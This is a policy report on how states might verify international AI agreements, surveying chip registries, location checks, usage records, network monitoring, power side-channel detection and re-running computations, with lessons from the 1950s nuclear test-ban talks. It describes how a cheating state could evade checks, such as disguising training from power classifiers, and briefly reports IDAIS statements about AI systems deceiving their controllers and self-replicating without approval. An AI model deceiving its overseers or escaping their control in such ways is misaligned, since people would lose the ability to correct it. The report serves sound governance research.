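# Proposing AI verification mechanisms before they work: agenda-setting and premature commitment

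## Verification goals, mechanisms and the choice of when to propose them

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it, mainly by detecting violations. Arms control depends on it, because a government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rival has given it up too. In recent years, scientists and policy researchers have been working out how states might verify agreements about artificial intelligence, such as a limit on the size of the models that anyone may train. Most of the methods they propose do not work yet, so they have to choose whether to publish an idea early, to attract money and official interest, or hold it back until someone has shown that it works. Physicists and diplomats faced the same choice in the late 1950s, when they tried to design a monitoring system for a ban on nuclear tests.

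### Terms

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. Examples include a seismic station, a usage record made by an AI chip, and an inspector with the right to enter a data centre. A verification goal states what should be checkable without specifying a method.

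From here on, verification means checking compliance with an agreement. Engineers also use the word for checking a model against its own specification, which need not involve a second party, an agreement or anyone with a reason to cheat. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word in this engineering sense, in its part on "assessing if the system works as specified".

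### Four levels of specificity

A proposal can contain a goal, a class of methods, a specific design with numbers, or a binding commitment, and many contain several. The table shows one idea, a limit on large training runs, in each of these forms. Its numbers are invented.

| Level | How the idea reads |
|---|---|
| Goal | States should be able to check that nobody trains an AI model above an agreed size. |
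| Class of methods | AI chips should report how their owners use them, without revealing the data or the model. |
| Specific design with numbers | Each chip signs an hourly record of its work. Inspectors compare the records with the owner's declarations and catch any undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, with 95% probability. |
| Binding commitment | From 2030 the parties will sell only chips with this recorder, and will admit inspectors within 48 hours wherever records and declarations disagree. |

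The "agreed size" is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. The recorder is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to AI chips that reports or limits how the chips are used.

People can object to the goal on political grounds, or doubt that anyone will ever reach it, but it contains little they can measure. The design can be plainly wrong, and this one is, because a large training run can finish before the inspectors' deadline. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 289,000 chip-days. An owner with 10,000 such chips finishes in 29 days, one day before the deadline, and chips twice as fast would cut that to about two weeks. Whoever published the design would have to withdraw it or change the deadline, while someone who had asked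 only for chips that report their use would have nothing to retract. But a design is also useful because engineers can build it, estimate its cost and attack it, which they can't do with a goal.

Governments can make commitments at any of the other levels. They can bind themselves to a goal and choose the method later, or they can bind themselves to a mechanism or a number before anyone knows how well it performs. This report calls the second case premature commitment.

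Researchers who work on AI verification already separate goals from mechanisms to some extent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear safeguards, breaks verification into subgoals, and lists candidate mechanisms under each. To test the framework's flexibility, the paper checks that it can also describe unusual systems, such as those that rely only on whistleblowers, only on intelligence agencies, or on accounts of a data centre's operations without devices on the chips. A goal can therefore remain in place even if a particular mechanism fails, provided that people remember that the two are separate. The paper's candidates include methods already proposed for AI agreements and any others that would exploit a known "fingerprint" or resource requirement of AI work. The list is therefore a set of possibilities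 to investigate rather than a catalogue of available tools.

### What makes a mechanism immature

Some mechanisms are immature because nobody has tried them. They exist as a description in a paper, and their detection rate is a guess.

Others have worked in a laboratory, typically on a few chips that their designers control. Small trials can hide problems that appear at full scale. For example, a system that raises a false alarm on 1% of honest training jobs has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of raising none in a trial of 50 jobs, so its designers may well conclude that it makes no mistakes. If it then monitors 20,000 honest jobs a year, it will raise about 200 false alarms. If one real violation also occurs that year and the system has a 90% chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in 200 will point to a real violation. Each of those alarms could turn into a diplomatic dispute.

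A mechanism can pass even a large trial and remain immature if everyone in the trial cooperated. A state that wants to cheat may forge the records, split a large run into pieces that fall below the threshold, or move the work to chips it never declared. If inspectors would catch forged records 95% of the time and hidden chips 20% of the time, the effective detection rate is 20%, because the cheater chooses the method. Estimating that rate requires a test against a determined opponent with something like a state's resources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore included red teaming in its method, with people playing the cheater and trying to defeat the mechanism.

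A verification goal can be achievable even when the mechanism proposed for it is immature. Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. This access is more intrusive, which creates a political problem, because a government that would accept a recorder on its chips might refuse to let foreign inspectors into the building.

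### The Venice statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. These are unofficial, or "Track II", dialogues, in which participants come from rival states but do not speak for their governments. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted the third dialogue in Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account from the organisers' side, dates it to 6–8 September, while IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives 5 September as the start.

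The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who work on governance, also signed, along with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and researchers from the AI companies Anthropic and Zhipu AI. Verification was one of the topics on the first day, and the scientists presented their statement to policymakers on the second.

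IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three requests, which sit at different levels. The first is for emergency-preparedness agreements between states. The second is for a "Safety Assurance Framework", under which developers would have to show that their most capable models are safe before deploying them. The third is for independent research into safety and verification.

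- **Global AI Safety and Verification Funds.** The signatories wanted states, philanthropists and companies to pay for the research through a series of funds, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. This is a goal with a budget request attached. It tells researchers what problem to work on and leaves the method open, and it puts no figure on the fraction.
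- **Privacy-preserving and secure verification methods.** These would let an outsider check a claim about an AI system without learning the secrets behind it. That is a class of methods. The first use the signatories had in mind was for states to check developers, for example whether a company's reported test results are true. Checking the claims of other states, including their declarations of large training runs, would come "in the future".
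- **Hardware on chips.** "Eventually", the signatories wrote, comprehensive verification could combine independent audits, software such as audit trails, and hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips. These are again classes of methods, this time with a postponement built in. There is no chip design, detection rate or date.

The signatories outlined binding commitments but did not design them. They suggested that an international body could, over time, commit to using verification methods to enforce domestic safety rules, and that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

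No measurement could therefore refute anything in the Venice text, and no government or chip maker is stuck with a number that the signatories picked too soon. The signatories also asked for international teams to stress-test the methods, which is the right response to the problem of the uncooperative party. The text's weakness is that an official who accepted all of it would still not know what to build, what it would cost or how well it would have to work.

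### Before and after Venice

The group's statements became more specific up to Venice. The first, in October 2023, was very general. In the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists asked for "an international coordination process" for advanced AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, named things that AI systems should never do, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. It paired these "red lines" with domestic regulation and international collaboration to enforce them. The Venice statement added the funds and the classes of methods. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the Berggruen Institute's own magazine,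 described the outcome as "the most substantive consensus so far".

The group has not gone on to propose a design. In July 2025 it met in Shanghai and called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. According to IDAIS's own summary, the statement was mainly about evidence that AI systems can deceive the people who control them. Its red lines concern the behaviour of AI systems, which may be harder to check from outside than the size of a training run, and the statement gives no method for verifying them. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, remarked in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of the content echoed earlier statements. It considered the urgency new, since the scientists now described some of the dangers as present.

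The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt with criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from an institute that Yao heads at Tsinghua University, summarises the declaration as a call for states to recognise a common threat. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), contains no proposal for checking states' compliance. The word "verification" appears only in reference to confirming the identity of a model's users and proving mathematically that software is correct.

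London was more concrete than Venice on other matters. The signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release, written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The request for thresholds goes directly from a class of methods to a binding commitment and leaves someone else to supply the numbers. The change of subject probably explains why verification between states dropped out. Governments are on the same side against a terrorist group, and they have less reason to suspect one another of cheating. Still, the group's later statements do not show a steady progression from goal to working mechanism after Venice.

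### The case for speaking early, and two worries

The case for proposing mechanisms early rests on agenda-setting, which means changing what officials, funders and researchers treat as a problem to work on. Mechanisms take years to develop, and few people will pay to develop something they have never heard of. Governments may be willing to conclude an agreement only for a short time, and that opening is of little use if research begins when it arrives. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for a research centre at Tsinghua University, Dong Ting argues, for example, that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should treat verifiable safety as a joint scientific project and work out, among other things, how outsiders could run checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets. The London signatories wrote more generally that "preparing before capabilities emerge,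 rather than after, must now be the default posture."

One worry is that a mechanism proposed before it is ready will be discredited, and that the goal it serves will lose support too. New data may show that the mechanism performs worse than its designers said, or people may come to suspect the motives behind it. The other worry is that the mechanism will be adopted too soon. Once a provisional design or number is in a treaty, a law or a production line, institutions form around it, and changing it means renegotiating an agreement.

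Both worries apply most to designs and commitments, so announcing goals early and designs late might bring the benefits of agenda-setting with less of the risk. But it is hard to discuss a goal without a design, because funders will ask what their money would buy and officials will ask how the verification would work. Proponents will naturally answer with an example, which opponents can then treat as the proposal. The nuclear test ban offers a long record of how far goals, designs and commitments stay separate in practice. The Venice signatories also cited nuclear-age precedent when they wrote that trusted verification methods "have allowed, and could allow again" specific agreements between states.

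In 1957, at United Nations disarmament talks in London, the Soviet Union proposed suspending nuclear tests for two or three years, with control posts to monitor the suspension. The Western powers tied any suspension to a halt in producing nuclear material for weapons. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide monitoring system, although they had records of only one underground explosion with which to assess its seismic part. Unlike the scientists in Venice, they came as government delegations. Treaty negotiations opened that October. In January 1959, the American side presented data from newer underground tests and argued that the system would perform worse than the experts had thought. The Soviet side regarded the experts' report as settled, and another technical meeting at the end of the year ended in disagreement. In August 1963, the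 United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests and has its own global monitoring network, opened for signature in September 1996 but has not entered into force.

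## How ready the proposed AI verification mechanisms are

Inspectors checking an AI agreement would have to establish that a state's declared work is what the state says it is, and that the state is doing no undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem this way, then distinguishes undeclared work that could be running in a data centre the inspectors know about from work in one they don't. Most of the mechanisms below address only part of this problem.

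### Counting and locating chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so chips are easier to track than data or software. The simplest way to track them is a registry, in which states declare where their chips are, inspectors visit to count them, and owners report every sale or move. Scher and Thiergart think states could set this up without new technology, although millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally.

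Inspectors can check for missing chips by asking to see a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, a sample of *k* chips will reveal at least one absence with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 1% missing, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a version for American export controls in which officials name particular chips and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The formula doesn't cover chips that were never registered.

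A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means the reply came from within 1,500 km, and probably from within 1,000 km, because light in optical fibre is about a third slower. Using several servers narrows the area. The check shows that a device holding that key is somewhere in the area, but it doesn't show what the device is computing, and it can't find chips that are still in boxes.

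This mechanism is closer to use than most. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype has worked on NVIDIA's H100 chips and that NVIDIA is developing its own version. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The weak point is the secret key, since anyone who obtained it could answer from another location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect the key well enough to stop a state from obtaining it.

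### Inspecting data centres

In the inspection Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator first sends an inventory with serial numbers and a plan of the racks. On site, the inspectors check who their hosts are, compare a sample of serial numbers with the inventory, test whether the machines run, and photograph what they find. They ask further questions about any mismatch.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rates physical inspection as currently deployable. The most demanding kind of inspection, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, is not yet feasible. The obstacles to ordinary inspections are mostly organisational, such as states' lack of trained inspectors, reliable inventories and a right of entry.

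An inspector's visit shows which hardware was in the building that day, but not what the hardware computes, and a determined host can stage the visit. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had done this to conceal chip smuggling to China. Cameras can cover the time between visits, as they do at some nuclear sites, but neither cameras nor visits help with undeclared buildings. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities.

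### Usage records signed by chips

A usage record would show what a chip has been doing. The simplest kind counts operations. A more informative kind, which Ansari describes from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit, uses snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At intervals during training, software built into the chip copies the weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. Later, the inspectors collect hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a training history that matches them.

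Records like these would let inspectors compare the chip time a data centre has available with the chip time its operator can account for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year. The run of 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example needs about 289,000 of them, or 8%, so the operator would have to account for more than 92% of its chip time to rule out one such run in a year. A data centre with 500 chips could not complete the run in a year alone, but it could contribute to one. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

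Some of the necessary hardware already exists. The H100 chip has counters for operations, memory access and network traffic, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can be used to verify what code is running in it. According to Ansari, this doesn't yet work for jobs spread across several chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

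The main alternative is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a separate processor that sits beside the AI chip in a shared tamper-proof enclosure and monitors the data going in and out. It could be slower and simpler than the AI chip, which would make it easier to secure, and technicians could fit one version to existing chips. Each side would still need to be confident that the other had not built in a secret way to bypass it. Ansari classes both the counter and the FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

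### Monitoring network traffic

Inspectors could monitor a data centre's network cables instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device through which all traffic between a data centre and the outside world would have to pass. The device first standardises details such as packet timing, which could otherwise carry hidden messages, and then hashes the contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and can tap the same line to check that nothing else reaches the inspectors.

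Later, the inspectors ask for the data behind a random sample of the hashes, which keeps the work manageable. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared computation produces it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

If all this worked, the results of hidden computations could not leave through the monitored cables. Someone could still run a hidden computation inside the building, and the design relies on guards or cameras to stop people from carrying the results out or adding a cable. The device is still only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts, but the secure facility is a separate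 project.

Scher and Thiergart prefer a cruder approach, limiting the network's speed. They imagine groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the groups to exchange the large updates needed to train a model together. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is much less confident, because newer training methods need less communication. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also found no analysis of which speed limit would stop a large training run without disrupting legitimate work.

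A related idea is to build chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones. MIRI's 2026 *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's survey, which MIRI also published, mentions a growing market for chips that specialise in running models. A determined state might still manage to train models on those chips, so the agreement would need chips designed to prevent training.

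### Monitoring power

A chip's pattern of electricity use depends on the work it is doing, and an inspector can measure the current from outside the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected classifying work this way to be difficult against a state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. In April 2026, Ansari could still find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Two sets of experiments have since produced some numbers.

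Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They trained a classifier on labelled examples and tested it on models that were not in those examples. It distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had been given examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at one telltale feature of training raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule after seeing the problem, so its performance against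 a disguise invented by someone else is unknown.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so its designer doesn't have to anticipate disguises. The test-day recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared work, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

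These are strong results for a small experiment with one chip and a tiny model by current standards, at 168 million parameters. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands at once. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. If the recording entirely omits a declared type of work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which makes the omission obvious. But if the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures, but not all.

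Power draw indicates the amount of computation less reliably than its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden work a chip could have done.

### Re-running parts of a declared computation

Inspectors can also repeat some of the declared work on a machine they trust. The operator first commits to a record of the job, including the data, code, settings and hashes of intermediate results. The inspectors then rerun randomly chosen pieces and compare the results with the record. A match shows that a piece was run as declared but doesn't rule out undeclared work, so inspectors would combine this check with chip-time accounts, network hashes or power readings.

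The technical obstacle has been rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the answer. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software, so repeating a computation honestly can give slightly different results. If inspectors accept near matches, a cheater can hide something within the difference they allow.

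One response is statistical. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier uses a trusted copy of the model to score how well each word or word fragment of the output fits the declared settings, combines many scores, and decides whether the batch looks honest. Work in 2026 went further and obtained exact matches:

- **Running a finished model.** Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard software gives identical results to the last bit if the inspectors know the chip type, the software versions and a few settings, including how many requests the chip was handling at once. The exceptions were some routines for compressed models. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip, so inspectors may not need the same hardware as the operator.
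- **Training a model from scratch.** The company Gensyn trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters in such a way that anyone can repeat any single step on consumer hardware and get exactly the same numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, put the price at about five times the cost of normal training.
- **Adapting an existing model.** *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched. The method also rejected the forged records in a small trial, which did not set out to estimate a detection rate.

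The scale is still modest. Gensyn's model trained on about 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/2,000 of a run of 10²⁵. Gensyn also published its data and code, which a government or a company with secrets would refuse to do. For a secret model, the two sides would need a computing centre that both trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

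### Interviews and whistleblowing

Large AI projects employ many people, and any of them might report a violation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists protection for whistleblowers alongside software and hardware mechanisms. An agreement would typically give staff a protected channel for reporting narrowly defined violations. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Neither method needs new technology, and both can reveal an unregistered data centre.

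The surveys differ on how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Both views are reasonable. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them together, in which case the chances are far from independent. It is also hard to imagine testing such a programme against a repressive state, so its detection rate may stay unknown even after years of use. States would have to build protection for whistleblowers that still works when the employer is the government.

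### What the surveys conclude

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that "the vast majority" of the approaches they reviewed were not ready and needed years of research. They still considered verification feasible at short notice, given enough political will, because inspections can substitute for many of these approaches.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. One uses functions built into chips, two use devices outside the chips (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself. If all six were fully independent and a cheater had an even chance of getting past each one, the chance of getting past them all would be one in 64.

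The layers are only "largely" independent, however. Both kinds of outside device send their data to trusted computing centres for analysis, so a flaw in the centres would damage both layers. The paper also lists much that is still missing. Engineers have to design and manufacture suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and the trusted centres have to be built. Researchers still need a way to confirm from intercepted traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared job, and tests that detect data designed to fool a partial re-run. According to the paper, the three technical layers will probably be open to circumvention until there is substantial progress on this work.

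In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret purposes, and treaties may have to cover even those uses. They still concluded that many agreements are verifiable today. These are mainly agreements such as pooling resources for a common project, so the conclusion is closer to Scher and Thiergart's less optimistic view than it sounds. They judge that rules on what data centres may compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. For detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

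In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), an American, Chinese and European group writing for the Safe AI Forum, sort possible verification mechanisms into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements will require more research, testing and discussion with authorities and industry. The Forum also organises the dialogues that produced the Venice statement, yet two years after that statement the paper still presents options to explore.

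The estimates of how long the work would take are rough, and they assume that someone pays for it.

| What has to be ready | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Less than a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks for exported chips | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Location checks that resist a state | At least two years | Scher and Thiergart |
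| Secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, then fitting | Scher and Thiergart |
| Operation counter built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years to spread | Ansari |
| Verifiable rules for data-centre computation | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Some of the disagreement comes from assuming different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, and a check that some smugglers evade can still do that. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that spends billions of dollars on cheating. The dispute over network speed limits is more substantial, because it depends on how future training will work.

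Ansari observes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as operation counters and cryptographic proof of training, are rated the least mature. Ansari also warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the controls. Since then, researchers have made clear progress on re-running and power monitoring, which need no new AI chips. Ansari's observation still holds for mechanisms that have to go inside the chip.

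### How far the comparison with seismology holds

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that can travel thousands of kilometres. The government responsible can try to weaken the waves but can't stop them, and it doesn't control seismometers in other countries. By contrast, most evidence about AI comes from sources that the inspected party controls, including the chip that signs a usage record, the software that reports its activity and the documents in the inventory.

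Power use comes closest to a seismic signal, since every operation a chip performs uses energy. Gargiulo and Kulp stress that their probe belongs to the inspector, whereas the operator's software could falsify the chip's own readings. But the probe has to be on the cable, so they expect that using it would require access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site, while a seismometer can work from outside a rival's test site. From farther away, infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, but not whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather.

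Seismologists face a similar difficulty in distinguishing detection from identification. They may record a tremor clearly and still be unable to tell whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it. For a large data centre, too, detection is easier than identification.

AI also changes much faster than the rock that seismologists study. Rock transmits waves today much as it did in 1958, so seismic measurements remain useful for decades. The computation used to train leading AI models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, and a new chip or training method can change both the electrical pattern and the amount of communication between chips. Even a software update can change the rounding that an exact re-run depends on. So a mechanism that passes its tests this year may need testing again before a treaty takes effect.

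AI researchers have one large advantage because their experiments are cheap to run and repeat. The experts at Geneva could not repeat an underground explosion on demand. Kimpson recorded 188 episodes of hidden training in a day, and a critic who doubts the result can download the data or rent a chip and rerun the experiment. Inspectors can also repeat a declared computation exactly, which has no counterpart in seismology.

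There are broader objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Cankaya and colleagues note that computing power has far more civilian uses than the materials for a bomb, so limiting it costs an economy much more. Scher and Thiergart add that a lost or stolen AI chip is hard to find because it resembles any other computer and has no distinctive emissions. There is also no agreed equivalent of a nuclear test, a single event that everyone recognises as the thing to ban. These are good reasons not to copy a nuclear treaty, and not to assume that rivals will restrain themselves over AI because they did so over nuclear weapons.

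They matter less for a comparison of method. In both cases, scientists from rival states have to predict how well a monitoring system will work before anyone has built it at full scale, and politicians may rely on the prediction. The Geneva experts extrapolated from one explosion to a worldwide network. The best power-monitoring results of 2026 come from a single chip in a laboratory, and Cankaya and colleagues want their device to work for data centres with 100,000 chips or more.

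## How naming a goal early can direct research money and official attention

Someone has to pay for the step from one chip in a laboratory to a working data centre. Supporters of early proposals think that naming the goal helps to find the money. Their argument has four premises:

1. Verification research stays short of money as long as nobody has asked for it.
2. A request from credible experts changes what funders and officials treat as important.
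3. The new money produces methods that work.
4. The methods are ready by the time governments are willing to conclude an agreement.

An early proposal leads to a verified agreement in this way only if all four conditions hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 24% (0.7⁴). The proposal could still be a good bet, because a statement requires little from its signatories and a verified agreement might be very valuable.

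President Eisenhower made a similar argument in April 1958, when he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging him to agree to technical talks. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* quotes the letter, which calls such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Eisenhower argued that if scientists settled the practical details first, an agreement could start to operate soon after ratification. American seismology is a good test of this reasoning because historians know what the government spent, what the researchers found and when.

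### Why officials might listen to experts

The customer for a verification method is usually a government that has signed an agreement or is close to signing one. Until then, no ministry needs the method and few companies can sell it, so the research would understandably be short of money. It is less obvious that a statement by scientists can change this.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy, is the usual starting point. Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A proposal has its best chance during what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when someone can connect all three. Specialists rarely have time to develop a proposal after the window opens, so the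 successful ones have one ready, often after years of getting officials and colleagues used to the idea.

This supports preparing early. But Kingdon also found that prominent politicians have more influence than specialists over which subjects get attention, while specialists have more influence over the options politicians then consider. If so, scientists can have a verification method ready but probably can't put verification on the agenda by themselves. Proposals also tend to drop out of consideration if specialists doubt they would work, which is a problem for anyone promoting an immature mechanism.

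Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler gave experts a larger role in their accounts of policymaking. In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who agree on how a problem works, what counts as evidence and what governments should try to do. Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem turn to these experts for advice, and some of the experts take government jobs.

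Adler's article in the same issue applied the idea to nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American scientists and strategists worked out how two enemies could both become safer by limiting their weapons. They discussed this with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings, and some of them joined the Kennedy administration. Adler argued that this prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In his account, the experts spread a goal and the reasons for it, so the case is better evidence for announcing goals early than for announcing mechanisms early.

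Scientists once got a specific mechanism onto the agenda of the test-ban talks. In 1962, at one of the unofficial East-West meetings known as Pugwash conferences, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet government formally proposed such stations that November. Within weeks, it suggested three sites and offered to let foreigners help with the installation. The American and Soviet governments then exchanged measurements of background noise at possible sites.

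The governments took up the scientists' idea, which is evidence of influence, but they did not reach an agreement. When the talks ended in January 1963, the Americans thought they might manage with seven stations on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept only three.

### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

Seismology was a small field in the 1950s. Researchers worked at a few tens of institutions around the world and kept most of their records on paper, which outsiders rarely saw. Richards and Zavales put U.S. government support for pure seismology before 1960 at about $700,000 a year. The Air Force also employed seismologists to study explosions, so the government's total spending on seismology was presumably higher.

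People had named the goal years earlier. In 1954, fallout from an American nuclear test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man, and this danger became the first argument for a test ban. In 1957, the Soviet Union offered to accept control posts. Even so, support for seismology stayed low.

After new test data cast doubt on the monitoring system that the Geneva experts had designed, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to look for improvements. The panel's report of 16 March 1959 outlined a budget of about $18 million a year (roughly $200 million in 2026 prices) for research and better instruments, about 26 times the earlier support for pure seismology. It also outlined $12 million a year for two years for chemical and nuclear underground explosions that seismologists could record.

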